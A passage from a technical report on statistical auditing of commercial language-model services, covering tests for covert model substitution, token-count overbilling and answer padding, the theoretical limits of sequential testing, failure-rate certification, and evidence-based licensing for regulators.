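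Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this situation in *API-TAIL*. The auditor sends 200 different prompts, sees only the text of the answers, and scores each answer with a local copy of the approved model. The score measures, in standard deviations, how unlikely an answer's words are under the approved model compared with the words that model usually produces. An answer from the approved model at the right temperature typically scores near zero.

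The auditor doesn't know the provider's temperature, so she picks the one that brings the total of the 200 scores closest to zero. Most legitimate settings shift all the scores together, and picking the temperature this way largely removes that shift. If a substitute model answers only some of the queries, a few answers will be surprising at any temperature. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3.

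To set the threshold, she runs the local copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations with different temperatures, penalties, instructions and precisions. For each configuration, she finds the count that 95% of honest audits do not exceed, and takes the highest of these counts as the threshold. In the experiments, the threshold was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

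Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 endpoints they classified as honest, serving either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. They then mixed in answers from other models. These are the detection rates for 200 prompts with 10% substitution.

| Approved model | Substitute | Answers up to 30 tokens | Answers up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | previous release, outside provider | 33% | 69% |
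| Qwen3.8-27B | previous release, developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | smaller model of the same family | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | cheaper model of the same family | 89% | 100% |

The test rarely detects the previous release of Qwen in long answers when that release comes from the developer's own platform. Even with 400 prompts and 25% substitution, the detection rate is 7%. This is a serious weakness for a regulator, because a developer that quietly goes back to an older model is one of the more plausible offenders.

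The choice of legitimate configurations affects both honest and dishonest providers. When Mei and colleagues left out the configurations with penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits with short answers. But adding a configuration to the set can raise the threshold and make substitution harder to detect. When they calibrated the rank test and the MMD test on the same set, neither detected any 10% substitution with 200 queries.

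The set also contains 4-bit versions of the approved model, which Zhu and colleagues treat as substitutes. Statistics cannot settle whether a 4-bit version counts as the same model. A regulator has to specify in the approval which precisions, settings and added instructions do, preferably after measuring how much each one reduces quality. It should also consider providers that spread their traffic over servers with different settings, because their answers come from a mixture of configurations and the set contains only single ones.

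### Turning fixed samples into running tests

The MMD test, the rank test and API-TAIL all use a fixed number of queries, so an auditor who repeats them until one raises an alarm will exceed the error limit. A provider can switch models at any time after approval, so a regulator needs versions of these tests that can run indefinitely.

The MMD test has a sequential version. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) replaces the single comparison at the end with a series of bets on how the two sources differ, and the test stops sooner when the difference is larger.

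The rank test is also easy to convert. If the models are the same, each rank is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, independent of the others. *Testing randomness* (2019) describes how to bet against such numbers. Before each prompt, the bettor chooses a payout for every possible rank so that the payouts average 1 over the whole range. For example, she might choose 1.5 for ranks above ½ and 0.5 for ranks below it.

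The original test's rank formula needs to change. With 100 reference answers and no ties, it gives a rank of exactly 0 about 1% of the time, while an evenly spread random number is practically never exactly 0. A bettor who learns from past ranks could exploit this difference and grow rich against an honest provider. In their comparison, Mei and colleagues use a corrected formula that divides by 101 instead of 100, which makes the ranks exactly even.

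API-TAIL is harder to convert because it estimates the temperature from all 200 answers together, so an answer has no final score until the audit ends. The regulator can treat each complete audit as one bet. Suppose an honest provider fails an audit at most 10% of the time, which leaves some margin above the 6.9% in the experiments. The bettor multiplies her wealth by 5.5 after a failed audit and by 0.5 after a clean one. If the provider is honest, the average multiplier is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. Two failures in a row take her wealth from 1 to about 30, above the threshold of 20. If the test detects the substitution 69% of the time, she needs about 3.8 audits on average, or 760 queries. Each audit needs new prompts, and the 10% limit has to hold regardless of what earlier audits found.

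These bets take longer to detect a switch if the provider has served the approved model for a long time first. After ten clean audits, the bettor has about a thousandth of her starting wealth, and if the provider then switches models, she needs six failures in a row to detect it. The remedy from the previous section, starting to bet a new portion of her capital at each audit, works here too.

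## A duty to report token counts truthfully

Most providers of commercial language models charge by the token and count the tokens themselves, so a provider can serve the model it promised and still overcharge for it. The requirement is that the count on the bill equals the number of tokens the model produced. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a sequential test for this requirement. Under certain assumptions, the test eventually detects a provider that over-reports, however it chooses its false counts.

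### Why one text can have several token counts

A model's vocabulary of tokens includes single characters, longer pieces and whole words, so different sequences of tokens can produce the same text. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the oldest city in the world. The model writes "Damascus" with two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could instead report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four tokens, and the user would see the same answer.

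Competition makes overreporting tokens more tempting. A provider that halves its price per token and doubles its counts earns as much per answer as an honest rival, but looks cheaper. It is unclear how often providers do this. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of commercial gateways that found billing deviations of up to 62.8%, though such deviations can have causes other than overreporting.

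A regulator could require providers to publish the model's token probabilities, so that customers could challenge a split the model would hardly ever produce. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that passes this check is NP-hard, so no known fast method solves every case. But a provider can overcharge without finding the longest split. With the small model Llama-3.2-1B, a simple method that reported only plausible splits overcharged users by up to 11.2% under a loose check, and by 1.8% and 0.28% under stricter ones. An auditor would miss this by checking reports one at a time and would need to check the average across many reports.

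### What the auditor estimates

The auditor draws a prompt at random from a fixed collection and sends it to the provider, which returns a text and its tokens. She works out how many tokens the model uses on average when it writes exactly this text in answer to this prompt. Suppose the model writes "Damascus" with two tokens 95% of the time and with three tokens 5% of the time. The average is 2.05 tokens, and an honest provider's reports for this text have the same average. A provider that always reports four tokens overstates the average by 1.95.

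Longer texts have too many possible splits to list, so she estimates the average by simulation. She has a copy of the model write the text again, blocks every token that would depart from it, and counts the tokens. Because blocking changes how often each split comes up, she weights each rerun by the split's probability in the unrestricted model divided by its probability under blocking. The number of reruns is random (about seven on average in the experiments), and a further correction based on that number removes the remaining bias. The estimate can be several tokens off for a single text, but it is right on average.

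Let E be the reported count minus the estimate. After each output, the auditor multiplies her wealth by

1 + λE

and flags the provider when her wealth exceeds 1/α. This is the payout from the section on group gaps, with E in place of D. The stake λ is never negative, so she gains only when a report is longer than her estimate. This is a test for violation, and its null hypothesis is that the provider reports truthfully.

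### The two guarantees

The first guarantee is that if the provider always reports truthfully, the probability that the auditor ever flags it is at most α. For this to hold, her estimates must use the model's exact probabilities, she must set each stake before she sees the output, and 1 + λE must never be negative. Truthful counts and her estimates then have the same average, so the payout averages 1 and Ville's inequality applies.

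The second guarantee is that the auditor is certain to eventually flag a provider whose *intensity*, I, is above zero, where I is the average number of extra tokens per output. The expected number of outputs this takes is finite. Both results hold however the provider picks its false counts, as long as it keeps to one policy, E stays within fixed bounds, and false reports only add tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove this for two kinds of stake.

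With a stake that shrinks to λ/i at the i-th output, detection needs no further condition, but it can take impractically long. If λ = 0.07 and the provider adds one token per output, the auditor's wealth takes more than 10^18 outputs to reach 20.

With a constant stake, wealth can grow exponentially, but the proof requires that

ln(1 + λI) > λ² Var(E) / (2B²),

where Var(E) is the variance of E and B is a positive lower bound on 1 + λE. In other words, the over-reporting has to be large enough compared with the noise in the estimates. The expected number of outputs is then at most ln(1/α), plus an allowance for overshoot, divided by the difference between the two sides. A constant stake therefore guarantees detection only above a certain intensity.

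In practice, the auditor would do better to learn the stake from earlier outputs, as the bettor does in the test for group gaps. Artola Velasco and colleagues suggest this too, but they give no bound on how long it takes.

Both guarantees require more than black-box access, because the auditor must know the probability of every possible next token. She can calculate these probabilities with a reference copy of the model or through supervised access to the provider's model. Artola Velasco and colleagues point to Article 74(13) of the EU's AI Act, which gives authorities access to source code when other checks are insufficient. That article covers only high-risk systems, so it would not apply to every service that bills by the token.

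### Audits of simulated providers

Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated providers of three open models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Gemma-3-1B-It and Ministral-8B-Instruct-2410. They drew prompts from 4,000 short English questions that people had asked chatbots on LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, and told the models to answer briefly. Each audit used α = 0.05 and examined at most 100 outputs. They audited an honest provider of each model 150 times, and the test never flagged the provider.

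The dishonest providers used two policies. Under the random policy, a provider splits one, two or three randomly chosen tokens in each answer. Under the heuristic policy, a provider makes the same number of splits but looks for plausible ones, and reports the true tokens if the result fails a plausibility check. The test detected both policies within about 70 outputs. Providers that added the fewest tokens took the longest to detect. Detection time also varied more under the heuristic policy, so some of those audits took longer.

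For comparison with these times, if the estimates had no noise and the provider added the same number of tokens to every answer, the auditor would need the following numbers of outputs with the stakes used in the experiments.

| Extra tokens per answer | Llama (λ = 0.07) | Ministral (λ = 0.13) | Gemma (λ = 0.19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 25 | 18 |
| 2 | 23 | 13 | 10 |
| 3 | 16 | 10 | 7 |

The researchers chose these stakes by running 400 honest trials per model, finding the largest stake that never produced a negative payout, and taking 90% of it. For Llama, this implies that honest reports in these trials fell at most about 13 tokens below their estimates. A shortfall of more than 14 tokens would make the payout negative and void the first guarantee. Longer answers would probably produce such shortfalls, so a regulator would need smaller stakes and more outputs than these experiments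 suggest.

The auditor does not seem to need an exact copy of the provider's model. When the simulated providers ran quantised versions and the auditor used the original, the results were similar. But the test assumes that the provider serves the approved model, so a regulator would have to check that separately.

### Why a strategic provider has trouble escaping

Unlike Volkswagen, a provider that over-reports tokens leaves evidence for the auditor whenever it cheats, because it earns the extra money only by putting a false count on a bill. It can make each false split of the text into tokens look plausible, but over-reporting still raises the average count above the one she calculates from the model. If it recognises her queries and reports their counts honestly, she can check old bills that customers have saved, which can also expose a provider that stopped cheating before the audit began.

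However, *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a provider can stay below the test's threshold by over-reporting some outputs and under-reporting others. In one simulation, a provider over-reported by 51% in total across 1,000 outputs and the test did not flag it. This does not contradict the second guarantee, which assumes that false reports only add tokens.

The weakness seems to come from the size of the stake. Hoque and colleagues' figures are consistent with a constant stake of about 0.01, at which the under-reports can reduce the auditor's wealth by more than the over-reports increase it, even though the average report is too long. With a small enough stake, her wealth grows in the long run whenever the average excess is positive, because ln(1 + λE) is then close to λE. In the 51% simulation, a stake of 0.001 would have taken her wealth past 20 by the twentieth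 output. She doesn't have to know the right stake in advance, since she can divide her starting capital among many stakes, including very small ones.

Hoque and colleagues also found that the estimates were mostly higher than honest counts on several collections of reasoning texts, so a provider could overstate its counts somewhat without being caught. This may have happened because they used ready-made texts, and the estimate is unbiased only for texts that the audited model wrote itself. A regulator should still check whether the estimates are too high on the actual model before relying on the test.

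Even a perfect version of the test would enforce truthful counts only on average. If a provider over-reports to one group of customers and under-reports equally to another, E averages zero overall. To catch this, the auditor needs a separate wealth process for each group.

### Hidden reasoning

Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Providers often charge for the tokens in this reasoning but show the customer only a summary. Without the full text, the auditor cannot calculate an independent average.

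Hoque and colleagues examined two audits designed for hidden reasoning, CoIn and PALACE. CoIn checks whether samples of the reasoning submitted by the provider are close in meaning to the answer. PALACE predicts the length of the reasoning from the question and answer. Hoque and colleagues inflated counts by up to 1,469% on average without CoIn detecting it, enough to turn a $100 bill into about $1,569. They also raised PALACE's predictions by 247%. More data would not help either audit, because the provider controls much of the evidence and can make it fit the false count.

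One alternative is to make the provider prove its computations. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the auditor poses as an ordinary customer and, after receiving answers, demands cryptographic proofs for a small random sample of them. The provider has already committed to a record of each computation, so it cannot change the record afterwards, and the auditor never sees the model. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and a check detects a false answer only 1% of the time, about 3,000 checks are enough to catch the provider with 95% probability. The prototype slowed the service by about 1%.

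*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that audits every call rather than a sample. The customer's software, any broker and the provider sign records of each call, and the auditor matches every accepted call to exactly one receipt. The provider must also support each receipt with either a cryptographic proof or a certificate from a sealed part of the chip. The auditor can then recompute the bill and reject it if there is a single mismatch. With signed receipts alone, the system ran at 94% to 107% of its normal speed on five models. In tests, the auditor rejected all 1,600 fraudulent requests. A regulator would have to require this kind of record-keeping, since a dishonest provider has no reason to adopt it.

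For visible text, charging by the character may be simpler than auditing token counts. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that if an answer's price is the sum of its tokens' prices, the provider has an incentive to misreport how it split the text into tokens unless the price depends only on the characters. Customers can count characters themselves. The provider's profit would vary from answer to answer, because its costs still depend on tokens, but it could set the price per character to keep the same average margin.

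### Honest counts of padded answers

A provider can also report token counts truthfully but make the model write more tokens, for example with a hidden instruction to elaborate. Chen and colleagues tried five ways to do this on four open models. Each made answers more than ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. The token audit cannot detect this because the model did produce the tokens, and charging by the character would not prevent it either.

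In their own test, Chen and colleagues ask each question twice, once normally and once with an added instruction that makes answers longer. If the provider is already padding its answers, the instruction lengthens them much less. With 20 questions, the detection rate was 85%, averaged over every share of padded answers from none to all. The false alarm rate averaged below 2%, though it reached 7% for one model with a harmless default instruction.

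The test flagged 7 of 15 commercial services that offered models from OpenAI's GPT family. Chen and colleagues say this does not prove deliberate padding, because they could not see how the services were set up. They also had no honest version of these services for comparison, so the test's false-alarm rate for them is unknown. To enforce a rule against padding, a regulator would first have to say how long an unpadded answer should be, or require providers to disclose any instructions they add.

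## Which requirements repeated testing can settle, and how many queries it takes

Each audit described so far came with its own argument that the test works, but a regulator drafting a new rule needs to know in advance whether any test could enforce it. Such a test must stay within its error limit and have power one, meaning it is certain to eventually reject a false null hypothesis. Some rules have no such test, and others have one that needs millions of queries.

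### When no test can succeed

The *null set* is the set of all evidence distributions that fit the null hypothesis. In a test of whether a model's failure rate exceeds 5%, it contains every distribution with a failure rate of 5% or less.

Suppose the model's true distribution lies outside the null set, but the set contains distributions arbitrarily close to the true one. Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Power-one sequential tests for P against Pᶜ* that any test with error limit α then rejects with probability at most α, however long it runs.

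This is because, for any number of queries n, the null set has a member whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is at most 1/n². Over n answers the divergence adds up to at most 1/n. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event in those n answers differs between the two distributions by at most √(1/(2n)). The test rejects with probability at most α under the null distribution, so under the true one it rejects within n queries with probability at most α + √(1/(2n)). For 5,000 queries this bound is α plus one percentage point, and the excess over α shrinks to zero as n grows.

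### When a test is certain to exist

Ram and Ramdas also prove that if the null set is *weakly compact*, a single test with error limit α has power one against every distribution outside the set.

- It contains its own limits. If distributions in the set come ever closer to some distribution, that distribution also belongs to the set. "Closer" means that the average of every bounded, continuous function of the score comes closer.
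- Its members cannot push probability off to infinity. For any small share, such as 1%, there is one bounded range of scores that holds all but that share of the probability, whichever member one picks.

If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the second condition always holds. The proof uses the *empirical distribution*, which is how often each score has come up so far.

1. Take any distribution Q outside the null set. Because the set is weakly compact, Q has a small neighbourhood in which every distribution has a divergence of at least some r > 0 from every member of the null set.
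2. If the null hypothesis is true, the empirical distribution after n answers lies in that neighbourhood with probability at most e^(−nr). This is a version of Sanov's theorem, a classical result on how rarely samples mislead.
3. The tester ignores the first N answers and then rejects as soon as the empirical distribution enters the neighbourhood. The probabilities in step 2 shrink so fast that their sum from N onwards is finite, and she makes N large enough to keep it within her error limit.
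4. If Q is the truth, the law of large numbers brings the empirical distribution into the neighbourhood eventually, so she is certain to reject.
5. A countable list of such neighbourhoods covers everything outside the null set. She runs one test for each and gives them error limits of α/2, α/4, α/8 and so on, which add up to α.

This test is slow. With r = 0.01 and α = 5%, the tester needs 761 answers before she may reject, whereas a bettor whose log-wealth grows by 0.01 per answer needs about 300. Ram and Ramdas also construct a wealth process that grows as fast in the long run as any bettor's could, whatever the true distribution. This process also relies on an infinite list of neighbourhoods, and they leave for future work a version that a computer could run.

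The theorem assumes that answers are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Its condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one of Ram and Ramdas's examples, the k-th distribution in the null set gives a score of 0 half the time and 1/k half the time. As k grows, these distributions approach one that always gives 0, which isn't in the set, so the set is not weakly compact. Yet every distribution in the set gives five zeros in a row with probability 1/32, so a regulator with α = 5% can reject the null after seeing them.

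### Bets on single answers and on batches

Ramdas and Wang point out that a test with some power exists exactly when an e-value with some power does, so the same question applies to bets. A bet is useful here if it makes the logarithm of wealth grow on average when the alternative is true. *On the existence of powerful p-values and e-values for composite hypotheses* (Zhang, Ramdas and Wang, 2023) proves that a useful bet against a finite null set exists exactly when the true distribution is not a mixture of the set's members.

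For example, suppose a regulator has banned two models, one that fails 25% of the time and one that fails 75% of the time, and wants to show that a provider is running neither. The provider's model fails 50% of the time. A bet on a single answer must pay at most 1 on average under each banned model. An even mixture of the two fails 50% of the time, just like the provider's model, so the bet also pays at most 1 on average under the provider's model and is not useful.

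A bet on two answers at once is useful. The two answers get different scores 37.5% of the time under either banned model and 50% of the time under the provider's model. The bettor can set a payout of 4/3 for different scores and 4/5 for equal ones. This payout averages exactly 1 under both banned models, but against the provider's model her wealth reaches 20 after about 93 pairs. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *The optimal betting wealth growth rate*, prove the general result that a power-one test against a given distribution exists exactly when a useful bet exists for some batch size.

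The bet on pairs works only if the same model produces both answers. A provider that switches between the banned models at random also fails 50% of the time, so it would pass the test. The section on licences covers this loophole.

### An average of bounded scores

Many requirements limit the average of a score between 0 and 1, such as a toxicity rating. Ram and Ramdas use this as their standard example of a weakly compact null set. If every distribution in a sequence has an average of at most *a*, the sequence's limit does too, so the test for violation has power one against every average above *a*. The null set of the test for compliance contains the distributions with an average of at least *a*. By the same argument, this test is certain to eventually approve any model with an average below *a*.

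A model exactly on the threshold complies, but no test can approve it with probability above α, because violating models come arbitrarily close to it. If the regulator runs both tests with α = 5%, the model stays undecided forever with a probability of at least 90%. Models just inside the threshold do get a verdict, but slowly. With a threshold of 5%, approval takes about 2,700 queries on average for a model that fails 4% of the time, and about 283,000 for one that fails 4.9% of the time.

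A rule should therefore include a *tolerance band*, a range of failure rates in which either verdict is acceptable. Suppose the band runs from 4% to 6%. The null hypothesis is then that the failure rate is at most 4% in the test for violation, and at least 6% in the test for compliance. At least one of these hypotheses is false for any model, so one of the tests is certain to end. If the bettor guesses the true rate correctly, a verdict takes about 750 queries at a failure rate of 4%, about 660 at 6%, and at most about 2,800 in between.

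Lawmakers have to decide where the band lies. If a failure rate above 5% is intolerable, the band should run from, say, 3% to 5%, and providers who want to be sure of approval must then stay below 3%. If 5% is a rough target, a band on both sides of it is probably fairer.

### "The model never does X"

It is easier to show that a model breaks a zero-tolerance rule, such as "the model never gives instructions for making a nerve agent", than to show that it complies. A compliant model has a failure probability of zero, so the bettor can set the payout at 20 for a failure and 1 for a success, and the average payout is still exactly 1. She loses nothing while she waits for a failure, and the first one ends the test. The probability of falsely rejecting a compliant model is zero rather than 5%.

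If the rule covers every input, the regulator doesn't have to sample at random either. An auditor may send the worst prompts she can find, because a compliant model would follow the rule on all of them. Failures provoked by methods such as red-teaming are therefore valid evidence of a violation. In the search for badly served groups, by contrast, sending questions she already knew the model got wrong would have broken the error limit. She still needs reliable scoring, because a program that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 will eventually "refute" a perfect model. A person should therefore confirm the failure before anyone imposes a penalty.

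Repeated testing cannot show that a model never fails. The null hypothesis of a test for compliance is that the failure rate is above zero, which includes rates arbitrarily close to zero, so by the first theorem even a perfect model gets approval with probability at most α. A million clean answers are not enough, since a model that fails once in ten million queries has a 90% chance of producing them. A legislature can ban a behaviour and punish any instance of it, but it cannot sensibly require proof, as a condition for entering the market, that the behaviour never occurs. The condition has to set a maximum failure rate above zero.

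### An average of unbounded losses

Suppose an AI agent books travel, and its mistakes must cost customers no more than $1 per booking on average. A model whose mistakes cost 50 cents per booking complies. A second model behaves the same way, except that it loses $1 million on one booking in a million. Its average is $1.50, which violates the requirement, but in a test of a few thousand bookings the two models would almost certainly look identical. Even a test of millions of bookings would probably miss the violation in a third model that loses $1 billion on one booking in a billion. However many bookings the regulator tests, every compliant model has a violating counterpart that would almost certainly look identical, so no test for compliance can approve any model with probability above α.

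The regulator can still prove a violation, as long as losses are never negative. The bettor can use the payout 1 + λ(X − 1), where X is the loss in dollars and λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.1, a single loss of $191 takes her wealth from 1 to 20. The null set is weakly compact even though losses have no upper limit, because a model with an average loss of at most $1 can lose more than $100 on at most 1% of bookings. If bookings can also bring unlimited gains, the regulator can't prove a violation either, since a rare, enormous gain could make up for all the losses the regulator sees.

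Testing can prove compliance only if the loss from a single booking is capped, for instance by a spending limit that the booking software enforces. A higher cap requires more queries. Even if the model never loses anything, proving that its average loss is less than $1 takes about 3,000 queries with a cap of $1,000 and about 3 million with a cap of $1 million. The regulator could instead limit how often large losses occur, for example by allowing a loss above $100 in at most one booking in 1,000. A test can always certify a ceiling on a rate like this one, given enough queries.

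### What it costs to certify that failures are rare

To certify a failure rate below p, the bettor tests the null hypothesis that the rate is at least p. Her most aggressive bet is that the model never fails. A failure then pays 0 and a success pays 1/(1 − p), which averages exactly 1 at a rate of p and less at any higher rate. After n clean answers her wealth is 1/(1 − p)ⁿ. It reaches 1/α when

n = ln(1/α) / −ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/α) / p.

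For α = 5%, ln(1/α) is about 3, so she needs about 3/p clean answers.

| Ceiling on the failure rate | Clean answers needed, α = 5% | Clean answers needed, α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 135 |
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 69,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 6.9 million |

No test of the same kind can achieve the same 5% risk of a wrong approval with fewer answers. A model with a failure rate of exactly p gives n clean answers with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a regulator who approves after fewer answers than the table requires would approve such a model more than 5% of the time. Cutting the risk of a wrong approval from 5% to 0.1% slightly more than doubles the number of queries, but cutting the maximum allowed failure rate by a factor of 50 multiplies it by about 50. Three million queries cost $30,000 at one cent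 each, or $3 million if a person has to judge every answer for a dollar.

A single failure takes this bettor's wealth to zero permanently, so good models often can't pass. A model whose true failure rate is a tenth of the ceiling p has about a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3/p queries. To pass with 97% probability, a model needs a failure rate of about a hundredth of the ceiling.

The bettor can protect herself by betting on a low failure rate instead of zero. These figures are for a ceiling of 1% and α = 5%.

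| Failure rate she bets on | Wealth after a failure | Clean answers needed if there are no failures | Extra clean answers for each failure | Average queries if she is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 0 | 299 | no recovery possible | 299 |
| 0.1% | × 0.1 | 332 | 254 | 445 |
| 0.5% | × 0.5 | 595 | 138 | 1,940 |

She can also split her capital equally between the two bets. She then needs 313 answers if none fail, only 14 more than with the all-or-nothing bet, and about 660 if one fails.

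For lower ceilings the last column grows in proportion to 1/p. A model that fails half as often as the ceiling allows needs about 19.5/p queries, or about 195,000 for a ceiling of 1 in 10,000. Bad models take far fewer queries to catch. Under the same ceiling, a model that fails once in 1,000 queries takes about 2,100 on average, if the bettor guesses its failure rate correctly.

A provider whose model fails the test may ask for another attempt. If each attempt starts again with a wealth of 1, the chance of a wrong approval grows with every attempt, as it does with repeated looks at a p-value. It also grows if the provider submits many slightly different models and sells the first one that passes. The regulator can prevent this by halving the error limit at every attempt, starting at 2.5%. The first attempt then takes about 3.7/p clean answers, and each later one takes about 0.7/p more than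 the one before.

Knowing where failures occur can reduce the number of queries needed. Suppose all of a model's failures come from medical questions, which make up 1% of its use. A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 on the overall failure rate is then equivalent to a ceiling of 1% on the failure rate for medical questions, so 299 clean answers to medical questions are enough instead of 30,000 to questions of all kinds. But this assumes the model never fails on the other 99% of questions, which no test can certify.

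### A proposal to certify a fixed failure rate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose certificates of this general kind. They argue that neither the EU's AI Act nor the main American framework for AI risk specifies an acceptable failure rate or a way to verify it. They follow the example of aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours.

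In Levy and Perl's procedure, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to, such as road images with a certain amount of glare. The developer then has to show that the system stays within that limit. Levy and Perl insist that setting the limit, like setting a speed limit, is a value judgement that engineers cannot derive from the system's behaviour. The choice is more pressing because it takes many tests to certify that failures are rare, so the authority also decides how much testing to require when it sets the limit.

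The second stage uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA starts from one input that the model classifies correctly, such as a picture of a pedestrian.

1. It creates many random variations of the picture within the permitted range.
2. For each variation, it records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these confidences follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, it tries a mathematical transformation that may make them fit.
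4. It uses the fitted curve to calculate the probability that a random variation pushes the confidence in a wrong answer past a set threshold.

gRoMA repeats this for many randomly chosen pictures of the same kind and averages the results. It then adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded numbers is likely to be from its true value. The system gets a certificate if the total is within the limit.

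The developer needs the model's confidence scores, which many commercial services do not provide, but not its weights. RoMA uses the scores to estimate the probability of failures that never occurred in testing. If the threshold is six standard deviations above the average confidence, the bell curve gives a failure probability of about one in a billion, even if the developer has tried only a few hundred variations. This extrapolation is also the method's main weakness, because a few hundred values can show that the middle of the curve fits but provide almost no evidence about events that happen once in a billion trials.

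The evidence for RoMA comes from much higher failure rates. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, its estimates were within 1% of the exact probabilities. On language models, random typing errors often produced confidence scores that did not follow a normal distribution. RoMA's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth in an exhaustive check, but Levy and Perl accept that RoMA cannot support a formal certificate in such cases. An error of 0.17 percentage points hardly matters when the limit is 5%, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a limit of one in a billion.

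When the bell curve does not fit, Levy and Perl suggest either checking every possible input, which is feasible only for small ranges, or narrowing the range until the curve fits. Narrowing the range is hard to reconcile with their first stage, because a developer allowed to redraw the range after seeing the results could leave out the inputs on which the model does worst, even if the certificate lists the gaps.

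Their main example is an automatic braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours. They divide this allowance among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, according to how often each occurs, but they report no measurements. They say the developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples a given level of confidence requires. To reach a margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence, gRoMA would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures, even if it estimated a failure probability of zero for each. A betting test at the same confidence needs 4.6 billion results with no failures.

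The gap is this large because, for a ceiling p, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/p² with Hoeffding's margin but only 1/p with the betting test. With a ceiling of 1% and α = 5%, Hoeffding's margin requires about 15,000 samples and the betting test 299. A regulator could keep Levy and Perl's two stages and replace the margin with a wealth process, treating RoMA's estimate for each picture as a score between 0 and 1. This would eliminate most of the sampling, but the result would still rely on the bell curve.

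Their test also uses a fixed number of samples, so the developer cannot stop it early or extend it. A certified system that fails a later test for compliance has not necessarily broken the limit, so Levy and Perl go too far in saying that a later test would either confirm or defeat the certificate. The system may have failed only because the margin was too wide, which they themselves see as a risk. To withdraw a certificate because the system exceeds the limit, the authority should run a separate test for violation.

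## A licence whose value depends on the test results

A certificate determines whether a provider can enter the market. The error limit caps the chance that a non-compliant provider gets one by luck, but not how many such providers try. If the market is valuable enough, even a 5% chance of a certificate is worth paying for.

Suppose a test passes 5% of non-compliant models, costs 10 to enter and gives access to a market worth 1,000. A provider that knows its model is non-compliant expects to receive 5% × 1,000 = 50, a gain of 40 after the fee. If the market were worth 100, the same provider would expect to lose 5. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, use these figures, in millions of dollars, for drug companies seeking approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. They assume an effective drug passes 80% of the time. If ineffective drugs outnumber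 effective ones by 20 to 1 and every company applies, 56% of the approved drugs are ineffective, even though only 5% of ineffective drugs pass.

To make applying unprofitable for non-compliant providers, the regulator has to set the error limit below the fee divided by the value of the market, a ratio of 1% here. But a very strict limit can also deter compliant providers. Singh and colleagues simulated a market in which the fee was 15% of the market's value. When they made the limit too strict, compliant providers passed less than 15% of the time, so applying was unprofitable for them too.

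The right limit therefore depends on how much the provider stands to earn, which regulators often don't know. Bates and colleagues estimate that a placebo has a 0.0625% chance of passing the two trials the drug agency usually expects. If the trials cost $50 million, a company submitting a placebo would lose $49 million on average if approval were worth $1 billion, but gain $13 million if it were worth $100 billion. These estimates leave out lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation. Querying an AI model usually costs far less than a drug trial, so providers could be more tempted to submit models that don't meet the requirement, unless the regulator charges a fee well above the cost of testing.

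### Earnings in proportion to the evidence

Bates and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a licence that caps what the provider may earn. The provider pays a fee C and takes the test, and the results determine the cap. The licence's expected value under non-compliance must be at most C to deter a provider that knows it is non-compliant. Dividing the licence's value by C then gives a quantity whose expected value under non-compliance is at most 1, which is an e-value. The licences that deter such providers are therefore exactly the e-values multiplied by C.

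The simplest licence has a value equal to the fee multiplied by the wealth process of a test for compliance. With the 5% ceiling on failures from the first section, a fee of 10, and a provider that bets on a failure rate of 2%, the licence has these expected values after 100 answers.

| True failure rate | Expected value of the licence |
|---|---|
| 2% | 65 |
| 4% | 19 |
| 5% | 10 |
| 8% | 1.5 |

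A model that fails 2% of the time needs about 380 answers to raise its licence to 1,000, which is the whole market. A good provider loses little from the cap because its wealth grows exponentially until the cap no longer matters.

The regulator does not have to know how large the market is, because the provider needs stronger evidence to earn all of a larger market. In a market worth 1,000, it needs a wealth of 100, which means an error limit of 1%. In a market worth 100, it needs a wealth of only 10, for an error limit of 10%. Bates and colleagues also prove that if a regulator has no idea how many bad providers might apply, only licences of this kind protect it in the worst case.

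Licences also solve the problem of repeated attempts. In the previous section, the regulator had to halve its error limit each time a provider tried again. Here the provider pays a new fee for each attempt, and if its model is non-compliant, it gets back at most that fee on average. It therefore can't expect to profit by submitting many non-compliant models.

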